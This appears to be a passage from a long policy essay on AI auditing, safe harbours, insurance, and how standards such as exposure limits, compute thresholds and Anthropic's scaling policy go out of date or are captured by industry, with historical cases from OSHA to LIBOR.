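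SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but for AI these hardly exist yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, describe AI auditing as a virtually non-existent field, without comprehensive standards for the audits or the auditors' conduct. The groups had an interest in avoiding compulsory audits, but their complaint seems accurate. Illinois has given the field until 2028 to develop standards auditors can use.

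### The case for and against safe harbours

Supporters of a safe harbour can answer the Judiciary Committee's objection in part. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care is already not liable to the people it harmed. If a certifier's standard requires at least as much care as a court would, a safe harbour removes only claims that should have failed anyway, and saves the cost of litigating them. It also protects careful developers from jurors' hindsight, and gives developers who would otherwise ignore a voluntary standard a reason to adopt it.

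Those benefits shrink if the standard is weak. Suppose the standard asks only for a basic safeguard that costs $500,000 and cuts the chance of the $100 million harm by one percentage point. It prevents $1 million of expected loss, for a net gain of $500,000. The full $2 million safeguard has a net gain of $1 million. If there are 100 developers, the safe harbour leads all of them to buy only the basic safeguard, whereas without it some would buy the full safeguard and the others would buy nothing.

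| Developers who would buy the full safeguard without a safe harbour | Net gain without a safe harbour | Net gain with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20 million | $50 million |
| 50 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 80 | $80 million | $50 million |

Even a weak standard is worth protecting with a safe harbour if fewer than half the developers would have taken proper care without it. But if the technology changes and the basic safeguard prevents only half as much harm, its net gain falls to zero, and the safe harbour does damage if even one developer would otherwise have bought the full safeguard. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how careful developers are now. People who think fear of lawsuits already makes developers careful will see a safe harbour as a gift to the industry, while those who think most developers ignore the risk of being sued will see it as a fair trade.

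A legislature can also limit how much a safe harbour protects. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a defence against some claims after a data breach if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, but they must catch up within a year whenever the framework changes. The first version of SB 813 allowed the Attorney General to dismiss a certifier whose methods had become obsolete. Both rules depend on the framework's publisher or the Attorney General noticing the problem. A presumption that victims can rebut seems safer, because anyone with a lawyer and a good expert can challenge the standard.

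Nuclear power offers a precedent for limiting the damages instead. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think a similar arrangement could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation and certification, though they acknowledge that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm an accident does. If an AI disaster does $100 billion of damage and the cap is $10 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $90 billion. The developer would have little financial reason to prevent that part of the loss, unless the certifier required precautions against it.

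### How insurers use a standard

Insurers have to estimate how careful a company is before anything goes wrong. For established risks, they use records of past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that such records will always lag behind AI agents, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. They want insurers to rely more on standards and test results. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this idea, but his co-authors include people from other insurers, universities and AI developers.

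Suppose an insurer covers the whole $100 million harm from the earlier example and adds 25% to the expected loss for its costs and profit. A developer with the $2 million safeguard has a 2% risk and pays $2.5 million a year. A developer without it has a 5% risk and pays $6.25 million. The $3.75 million difference more than covers the safeguard if its $2 million cost is also annual.

The insurer can offer this discount only if it can tell the two kinds of developer apart. If it can't, and half its customers are of each kind, it has to charge everyone about $4.4 million. The safer developers then overpay by nearly $1.9 million each. Some may drop their insurance, which pushes the price for the others towards $6.25 million. A certificate from a trusted auditor prevents this if it reflects a real difference in risk. If certified developers turn out to have a 4% risk instead of 2%, the discount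 should be only $1.25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

Insurers may also tacitly agree not to cover companies below a certain level of a standard, which could shut those companies out of any market where customers demand insurance. They can also refuse a claim if the policyholder misrepresented its certificate or let it lapse. This gives companies a strong reason to keep their certificates valid, but it can leave an injured person with nothing if the uninsured company goes bankrupt.

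Standards also matter to insurers because one ruling can change the legal position of all their customers at once. If a court decides that every developer should have used a certain safeguard, an insurer that covers 200 developers may suddenly face 200 stronger claims. Trout and colleagues argue that a widely used standard stabilizes expectations about what care requires. That is probably true in ordinary years, but a ruling like *The T.J. Hooper* against the standard itself would weaken the legal position of everyone who had followed it.

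Most insurers don't yet work this way with AI. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes and general liability, without insurers having priced it. Where insurers cover AI explicitly, they exclude risks such as a large failure at a model provider and limit payments to tens of millions of dollars. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey said they had mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that many insurers don't know what they are covering.

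### Does insurance make anyone safer?

Insurance can also make a company less careful. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, a fully insured developer saves $2 million by leaving it out, and the insurer pays for the extra accidents. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if insurers charge safer developers less or require safeguards in the contract.

Trout and colleagues give several examples of insurers doing more than this. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity, and it went on to write safety standards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, pushed carmakers to adopt automatic emergency braking. The Closed Claims Project collected American malpractice claims, which doctors used to develop better practices. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths while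 insurance became easier to get.

The medical case comes closest to evidence of reduced harm, because it includes an outcome. But monitoring equipment and drugs improved over the same years, so it's hard to know how many lives the claims data saved. The founding of Underwriters Laboratories shows only that insurers saw a reason to invest in standards. Simply comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. A better test would follow companies whose insurer suddenly began to require a standard, and compare their accidents with those of similar companies whose insurer didn't. No such evidence exists for AI yet.

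Insurers may also fund too little research into safer AI agents, because an insurer that pays for it bears the whole cost while its competitors can use the results. Raising premiums or excluding the risk may be cheaper. Trout and colleagues recognise this problem and call for a joint research body modelled on the highway institute.

### Where national rules limit coordination

The same AI product can carry different liabilities in different countries even if it is equally dangerous in all of them. The developer that bought the $2 million safeguard still has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million harm. In a country where victims must prove negligence, it should owe nothing, and an insurer would charge it mainly for legal costs. In a country with strict liability, where a court would probably treat the fault as a defect, the expected damages are $2 million and the insurer would charge about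 $2.5 million. The difference in premiums comes from the law, so comparing them would show very little about the developer's care.

Liability rules still differ between countries within the EU's common framework. The revised directive lets countries keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the state-of-knowledge defence. Finland and Luxembourg denied it for all products under the old rules. If they keep those laws, a manufacturer could be liable there, but not in a neighbouring country, for a defect that no scientist could have found.

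In the United States, the states set most of the rules. California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions and thresholds for frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but only Illinois requires an audit. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require one every six months by federally licensed auditors. A yearly audit could therefore be voluntary evidence of care in one state, mandatory in another and too infrequent under the federal bill.

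Governments would find it easier to agree on what an audit report contains than on its legal effect in court. California and Illinois both already require audit reports to give the results and explain how the auditor reached them. SB 813 also requires California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. A European judge could use such a report to establish what a developer had tested and what it knew, and then decide under European law whether the product was defective.

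## How shared references go out of date and how they are revised

An audit is only as good as the standard the auditor uses, and AI standards age quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continued for the 36 months that ISO and IEC normally allow for a project, the tasks would be 512 times as long at the end as at the start.

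Sometimes a reference goes out of date because the technology advances, as when AI models solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier within 14 months. Sometimes experts have already written a better text, but a law still refers to the old one. And sometimes the law leaves companies free to switch, but none of them gains by switching alone. A new edition is enough only in the first case. It won't change a law that names an earlier edition, and companies waiting for each other to switch may not adopt it.

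### Waiting for somebody else to switch

Suppose two AI companies use the same old test, which is worth 4 to each. A new test would be worth 6 to each if both used it, but a company that uses either test alone gets 0. If they must choose at the same time, both may stay with the old test.

The companies can escape the inferior standard if they move one after the other and each knows what the other wants. Once Company 1 has switched, Company 2 gets 6 if it follows and 0 if it doesn't, so it follows. Company 1 can predict this, so it switches. Farrell and Saloner (1985) found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that an industry does not get trapped in an inferior standard if its companies have complete information and identical preferences.

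An industry can get trapped with an old test if the companies are unsure about each other, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. Suppose Company 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the new test suits Company 2's products. If it doesn't suit them, Company 2 will keep the old test whatever Company 1 does. Switching is then worth 0.6 × 6, or 3.6, to Company 1, less than the 4 it already gets. If Company 2 has the same doubts about Company 1, neither will switch, even if the new test suits them both.

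In this example, a conversation would be enough. Company 2 has no reason to lie about whether it would follow, because it wants Company 1 to switch only if it plans to follow. Standards committees are useful partly because they give companies a place to have this conversation.

Company 1 could also run both tests for a while. If the second test lowers its payoff by 1, Company 1 gets 5 when Company 2 follows and 3 when it doesn't. The average is 4.2, so the experiment is worth making. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists this sort of bridging as one of four ways to make products compatible. In the other three, companies choose separately, negotiate in a standards body, or follow a leader.

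A slow changeover makes switching harder because early adopters bear more than their share of the temporary incompatibility, as Farrell and Saloner (1986) point out in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. For example, an AI developer that reports only a new safety test can't compare its model with competitors' until they report it too. But companies still using the old test can be left stranded once the others have switched. Farrell and Saloner therefore warn of the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which an industry moves to a new standard too readily.

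### How the United States froze a list from 1968

An exposure limit is the highest concentration of a chemical that employers may let workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour day. Most American limits come from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association despite its name. ACGIH called its numbers threshold limit values and says it does not intend them as legal standards.

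The exposure limits published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) became law because Congress wanted workplace rules quickly. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) turn existing federal standards into enforceable limits without public hearings. One of those standards, for government contractors, had copied ACGIH's list, as OSHA explains on its website. In August 1971, OSHA reissued the rule with the numbers printed in tables and no reference to any ACGIH publication, according to *Senco Products Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's penalties. Employers could now look up a limit in the rule itself, but later changes by ACGIH had no effect on it.

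ACGIH kept revising its list. Over about 20 years, it lowered 234 values and added 168 for chemicals with no federal limit, according to Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an advocacy newsletter that counted only 12 new federal limits in the same period. OSHA's own total since 1970 is 16, plus rules without a numerical limit for 13 carcinogens. For the solvent toluene, the legal limit was 200 parts per million, while a federal research institute recommended 100 and ACGIH recommended 20, according to EHS Today's *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't*.

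In 1989, OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule on 428 substances. The rule left 51 limits unchanged and raised one (OSHA, 1993), so it lowered or newly set the other 376. Companies and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged the rule in court, according to Judge Fay's opinion in the case. In July 1992, the court struck down the whole rule because OSHA lacked substantial evidence for it (Environmental Law Reporter, *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, 1992). OSHA had to justify each limit separately.

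Before 1989, it had issued 24 standards for individual substances in about 18 years. At that pace, 428 substances would take more than 300 years.

The ruling also removed limits nobody had objected to. Multinational Monitor (1992) quotes Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO, who thought the court's reasoning was sound but its remedy extreme. She wanted the unchallenged limits to stay in force while the agency reconsidered the others. The agency went back to enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

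Most of those limits still apply. FACOSH (2019), a council that advised the government on the safety of its own employees, described them as unchanged since 29 May 1971. OSHA itself now calls many of them outdated and inadequate, and publishes them in a table beside two sets of recommendations and the limits that California enforces. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) asked the public for better ways to manage chemicals.

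Excess inertia isn't the main reason for this, since an employer can adopt a stricter limit without waiting for anyone, and many large companies have. But in a survey of its readers, ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* found that 85% of safety staff still used the federal limits, compared with 35% who used ACGIH's and 24% who used their own company's. Stricter ventilation costs money, and an employer that pays for it can't count on its competitors to do the same.

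### Were the limits right in 1968?

Some limits were probably too high when they became law. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed ACGIH's evidence for its 1986 list of nearly 600 chemicals. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the chemicals. For 15 of those, ACGIH had cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this unpublished material, and some of it had apparently reached the committee by telephone.

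These counts don't show how many of the 1968 limits had the same weakness, but the history of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, is relevant to that earlier list. In the mid-1960s, ACGIH's committee proposed cutting the limit from 500 ppm to 50. Its main evidence was a set of animal experiments by a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, who had recommended 50 ppm. In 1966, the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, met 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. The committee then postponed the cut on the advice of the same Dow toxicologist.

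The 500 ppm limit, ten times the concentration the committee had planned to recommend, therefore became federal law. In 1974, vinyl chloride workers were found to have died of a rare liver cancer, and the federal agency cut the limit to 1 ppm later that year. Castleman and Ziem report that the industry met the new limit and soon resumed its growth.

Stokinger defended the limits in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years no worker whose exposure stayed at or below them had suffered serious health effects. In *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), Roach and Rappaport tested this kind of claim against the studies of workers and volunteers that ACGIH had cited. Of the people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had suffered the effects the limits were supposed to prevent. The figure for the 1986 limits was 14%.

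The averages depend heavily on one group of 1,182 people who worked with the explosive tetryl, 4% of whom were affected. Without them, the 1976 figure would be 27%. But researchers may prefer to study workplaces where people are already complaining, so none of these percentages is a good estimate for an ordinary factory. Even so, they make it hard to believe that the limits protected nearly everyone, which is what ACGIH's definition implies.

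Roach and Rappaport also compared the 1976 limits with the conditions in the cited studies. How far people's exposure was above or below the limit predicted very poorly how many of them were affected. But the limits tended to be higher for chemicals with higher measured exposures. Roach and Rappaport concluded that these limits reflected what industry then seemed able to achieve.

Neither study proves that companies deliberately corrupted the list. The government collected little data before 1970, so a committee that refused company data would have had much less data to use. Stokinger complained in 1969 that the chemical industry contributed far too little. But companies had reasons to choose carefully what they sent. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that called reporting data to ACGIH especially important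 where DuPont thought a limit was too low.

The missing documents also make the limits harder to revise. If a committee finds the number 50 in an old list with a note about "industrial experience", it can't tell whether that meant a study of 1,000 workers or somebody's impression. An AI standards committee could avoid this problem by publishing each number with its evidence.

### Compute thresholds in AI laws

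Several AI laws set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, and these are likely to go out of date even faster. In the EU, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶ in their laws on frontier developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ to decide which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

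Legislators had good reasons to choose computation. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. When the EU settled on 10²⁵ in 2023, GPT-4 was roughly at that scale, by outside estimates, and no company was known to have completed a training run as large as 10²⁶.

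Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that originally needed 10²⁵.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

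If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could match the original model after two years with about a ninth of the threshold. If it improves sixfold a year, the developer would need about a thirty-sixth.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.3. The paper measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so small developers may catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

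Training computation also doesn't account for what happens after training. For example, models did better in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests when they had larger token budgets.

Whether an ageing training-compute threshold should go up or down depends on which models it is meant to cover. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fourfold. After two years, a government that wants to keep covering every model as capable as those it first covered should lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁴, while one that wants to cover only the leading models should raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁶, 144 times the lower figure. Legislators who never stated which they wanted will struggle to agree on a revision.

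The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they can serve as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using them to select models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a full evaluation costs €500,000. Evaluating all 200 would cost €100 million. If the regulator evaluates only the 30 models above a compute threshold, and nine of the dangerous ones are among them, it spends €15 million and misses one. But if training becomes more efficient and four more of the dangerous models fall below the threshold, the regulator misses five of the ten.

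The regulator can catch some of the missing models if it has another way to select them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines which models get attention first, and an error in it does less harm than it would in a law with no other test.

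### What an outdated reference costs

The most serious harm from an outdated standard is usually false assurance. David Michaels, who then ran OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warned employers that complying with its "antiquated" exposure limits wouldn't guarantee their workers' safety, according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits*. An employer who hadn't heard the warning could reasonably assume that a legal concentration was safe. Castleman and Ziem add that manufacturers who were sued readily argued that they had expected exposure to stay within the limit and so considered their product safe. An AI developer could make the same argument about an outdated test. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court need not accept that argument, but a jury might.

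An outdated reference can also omit new hazards. The 168 chemicals that ACGIH added had no federal limit, however dangerous they were. Similarly, the obligations tied to the EU's threshold do not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations unless the Commission designates it.

Companies may spend money on precautions that no longer achieve much. By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, a scale that only the leading developers could reach two years earlier. Suppose that ten such models are later no more dangerous than models anyone can download. If each systemic-risk assessment cost €1 million, their developers would spend €10 million on assessments that protect hardly anybody.

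Better methods may also go unused. If a company invents a bias test that catches more unfair programs, it may still use the old test because a harmonised standard specifies that test and inspectors already accept it. The loss is hard to measure because people can't easily count the tests that companies decided not to use.

An outdated rule harms different people depending on whether it is too strict or too weak, and this affects which references get revised. A developer that pays €1 million for a pointless assessment knows what it has lost and can hire a lobbyist. A worker who breathes too much toluene may never learn that the limit was out of date. Legislators who wait for complaints will therefore tend to hear about rules that are too strict before those that are too weak.

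### Ways to keep a reference current

| Method | How the text changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | A committee has to reconsider it by a certain date | The committee may simply confirm an old text |
| Expiry date | It lapses unless someone renews it | There may be no reference at all for a time |
| Reference to the latest edition | The law follows each new edition automatically | A private body can change the law |
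| Delegated act | Officials change a detail without a new statute | They may be slow or give in to political pressure |
| Continuous editing | Editors correct it whenever they find a fault | People may be using different versions |

A review date, the mildest of these, requires the committee to look at the text but leaves the old version in force, so it leads to a revision only if someone on the committee wants one. ISO is replacing its fixed five-year review with dates that committees choose.

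An expiry date puts more pressure on the committee, because the standard lapses if the committee does nothing. But a European standard takes about six years on average to produce. If a standard expired after four years and its revision took six, companies would have no standard for two years, even if the committee began the revision on the day it published the original. They would then face the same problems that late AI standards have caused in the EU. Expiry probably suits a short list of test questions better than a full management standard, since testers can replace the questions in months.

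A law that refers to the latest edition of a standard changes whenever the standard does. Ohio's data protection law comes close to this, with a one-year deadline for catching up with a new edition. US federal regulations generally can't do it, because an agency may incorporate only a particular edition of an outside document and needs a further rule to adopt the next one. That restriction looks foolish in the case of toluene, but wiser in the case of two lead compounds once common in petrol. ACGIH's 1968 limit for both was 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre. In 1970, it raised one limit to 0.10 and the other to 0.15, which would have immediately weakened any law that followed the latest edition. The change was based partly on what appears to have been a telephone call from a DuPont employee.

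Delegated acts keep the decision with public officials. The EU's AI Act empowers the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless Parliament or the national governments object, normally within three months. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definition of a frontier model every year, but only the legislature can make them. The Commission's power suits a single number well, because everybody can see what has changed, but using it to decide what counts as fair hiring would be more controversial.

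A law could instead contain a formula, such as one that cuts the threshold to a third of its value every year. Companies could then plan ahead, and nobody would have to meet to set each new value. But if efficiency actually improved sixfold each year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years, and somebody would still have to correct the formula.

Continuous editing works well for HTML, the language of web pages. HTML is a "living standard", which its editors correct whenever they find a fault, and browser makers can test almost at once whether pages still work after a change. AI safety standards lack such a quick check. Auditors also need to know which text applied on the day of an audit, so editors can publish dated snapshots for them to cite. The public would also need to see who proposed each change, because it is easier to slip a weaker requirement into one of 50 small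 edits than into a new edition that everyone reads.

Whichever method a government chooses, it should keep each part of the reference separate. The American agency lost 376 new or stricter limits at once because they could only be upheld or struck down together. If a court rejects one test in an AI standard, the rest should be able to stay in force.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its own rules

A company can revise its own policy faster than a legislature can revise a law, but this gives other people less reason to rely on the policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

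The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Test results were often ambiguous, which made it harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped. It also believed that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

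These reasons are serious. If the tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, a rule that depends on a clear result will be hard to apply, which is an argument for revising almost any safety policy written in 2023. A pause by one company might also achieve little if a less careful competitor took its place.

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise just as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable and praised the emphasis on public risk reports. But he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

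In the assurance game, a developer may release because its rival is free to revise a promise to wait, even if the rival would have kept that promise. In the earlier example, a developer should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to wait. Suppose it puts the chance at 80% because the rival has promised to wait. Waiting is then worth 4 and releasing 3.6, so it waits. If it also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rival will rewrite the promise when the time comes, the 80% falls to 60%. Waiting is now worth 3 and releasing 3.2, so it releases.

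Perhaps no one was ever 80% confident that Anthropic would keep its old promise to stop. The company could always amend the policy with its own board's approval, and an earlier version already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. A developer that had noticed this would have trusted the promise less from the start. The rewrite therefore made the policy a more accurate description of what Anthropic would do, but it also removed one of the industry's few public commitments to stop.

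A developer could keep some of the benefits of both by making its tests easier to change than its promises. It could replace a saturated benchmark the same week and tighten a safeguard immediately, but weaken a safeguard only after giving six months' public notice or getting an outside body's agreement. The notice period would give rivals and governments time to respond, but a developer that had mistakenly adopted a pointless safeguard would have to keep it for those six months.

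## How shared references are captured and what limits capture

Anthropic announced that it had rewritten its policy and explained why, so anyone could judge its reasons. When a standards committee weakens a requirement, outsiders usually can't tell whether the members learned something new or one company got its way.

### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. They succeed because each company has more at stake than any other person or group affected. Suppose a weak bias standard saves each of ten software companies €2 million and costs each of a million job applicants €30. The applicants lose €30 million in total, and the companies gain €20 million. But a company will pay an expert to spend three years on the standards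 committee, while no applicant will do that work to save €30.

Stigler tested this idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers used them and where railways carried goods over longer distances, over which trucks competed less well. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, so engineering mattered as well as influence.

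The theory predicts who will try to shape a rule, but a rule that suits an industry isn't necessarily captured. For example, toy makers also benefit from a sound toy standard. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013) therefore argue that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that the rule shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately acted to cause that shift and plausibly succeeded.

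Suppose good evidence supports testing an AI system for ten weeks, but a standard recommends eight. The standard is simply wrong if the committee misread the evidence, outdated if eight weeks was enough when the committee wrote it, and captured only if somebody who wanted shorter tests got the number changed. The 1966 meeting on vinyl chloride comes close to capture, because companies objected there to a stricter limit and the committee then postponed it.

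Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule. A standard is worth repairing if capture is weak but may be worth scrapping if it is strong. Their definition of capture requires a consistent or repeated shift, which seems too demanding for standards because a committee can make one bad decision and leave it in force for a decade.

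### Packing a vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, and American states and cities write much of it into law. Around 1980, builders mostly ran electrical wires through steel tubes called conduit. A company, Indian Head, wanted the 1981 edition to approve a plastic alternative. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal also needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

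Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to become members and vote against the proposal to approve plastic conduit. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. At the meeting, their organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke. The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

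If all the recruits voted, the proposal would have passed by 390 votes to 164 without them. The steel companies would have lost if five recruits had stayed at home. The association had more than 31,500 members but only 784 votes were cast, so a group equal to less than 1% of the membership could cast 29% of them.

The association's board decided that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. A jury still found Allied liable under antitrust law and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Allied had claimed the immunity that companies have when they lobby a government, but the Court refused to extend it to a company that has an economic interest in a standard and votes on it in a private association of market participants.

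The steel companies' action and its effect are beyond doubt. It is less clear where the public interest lay, because the jury also found that Allied genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. If Allied was right, the meeting reached a good result. But the recruits hadn't studied the evidence, so their votes gave builders no reason to think Allied was right.

### Controlling an interpretation

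A company can also change what a standard means without editing its text. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most American states had made law by the early 1970s. Because a boiler can explode if it runs low on water, the code required a device to cut off the fuel when the water dropped to a certain level.

McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable.

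ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply himself. He warned that a delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above the required level. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. In fact, a device with a delay could comply if the installer mounted it high enough. Hydrolevel complained and got a partial correction, but never recovered and went out of business.

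In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. The Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to stop people from misusing its name.

This case meets the test more clearly than the vote on conduit. The code was meant to prevent explosions, but the answer, which a competitor had helped arrange, discouraged customers from buying a device that could prevent them. Arranging the answer also took only two people on a subcommittee, while the steel companies needed hundreds of people. AI standards use many words, such as "appropriate", that someone will have to interpret, so the people who answer auditors' questions may have as much influence as those who write the standards.

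### A contested international ballot

In 2007, Microsoft wanted the standards bodies ISO and IEC to approve Office Open XML, the format its Office programs use to save documents. Governments had begun to prefer documents in standard formats, and ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Ecma, an industry association, submitted Microsoft's format under a fast-track procedure. The specification was more than 6,000 pages long.

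The proposal needed the usual two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

| Ballot | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed |

In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the national committee shortly before it voted in favour. Many were Microsoft partners, and a Microsoft employee had emailed some of them to offer marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called the email a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. The first ballot would still have failed with a Swedish yes, because 18 of 70 votes, more than a quarter, would have been against.

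Several countries became P-members shortly before the first ballot, and most of them voted yes. Between the ballots, delegates met in Geneva for five days to settle about 1,000 proposed changes, and voted on most of them without discussion. Norway's standards body voted yes although most of its committee had objected, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the result, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

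The evidence of capture is mixed. The Swedish email was a deliberate attempt to influence a vote, but it failed. Nobody has shown that similar offers changed enough votes elsewhere to decide the second ballot. It's also unclear what the public interest required. Microsoft argued that a standard for its format would help people read billions of existing documents, while opponents said a second standard would make documents harder to exchange. IBM, which opposed the format, had a rival product to sell and lobbied too. Their competition at least exposed errors in the text that a less divided committee might have missed.

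### Bending the data behind a number

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was meant to measure how much banks paid to borrow from each other. Lenders used it to set interest on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each morning, each bank on a panel estimated the rate it would have to pay. For many years, the panel for the dollar rate had 16 banks. The administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight.

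Suppose the honest quotes are 5.00%, 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.15%. The middle eight run from 5.04% to 5.11%, and their average, which sets the rate, is 5.075%. Then the bank that should quote 5.11% quotes 4.90% instead. The administrator drops this quote, but it still pushes the 5.03% quote into the middle eight, which lowers the rate by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) to 5.065%.

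Quoting 3% instead of 4.90% would not help that bank, because the average would still use the same eight quotes. This protection fails once there are more false quotes than the administrator drops. In the table, the lying banks are the ones with the highest honest quotes in the middle group.

| Number of banks that lie | LIBOR if they quote 4.90% | LIBOR if they quote 3.00% |
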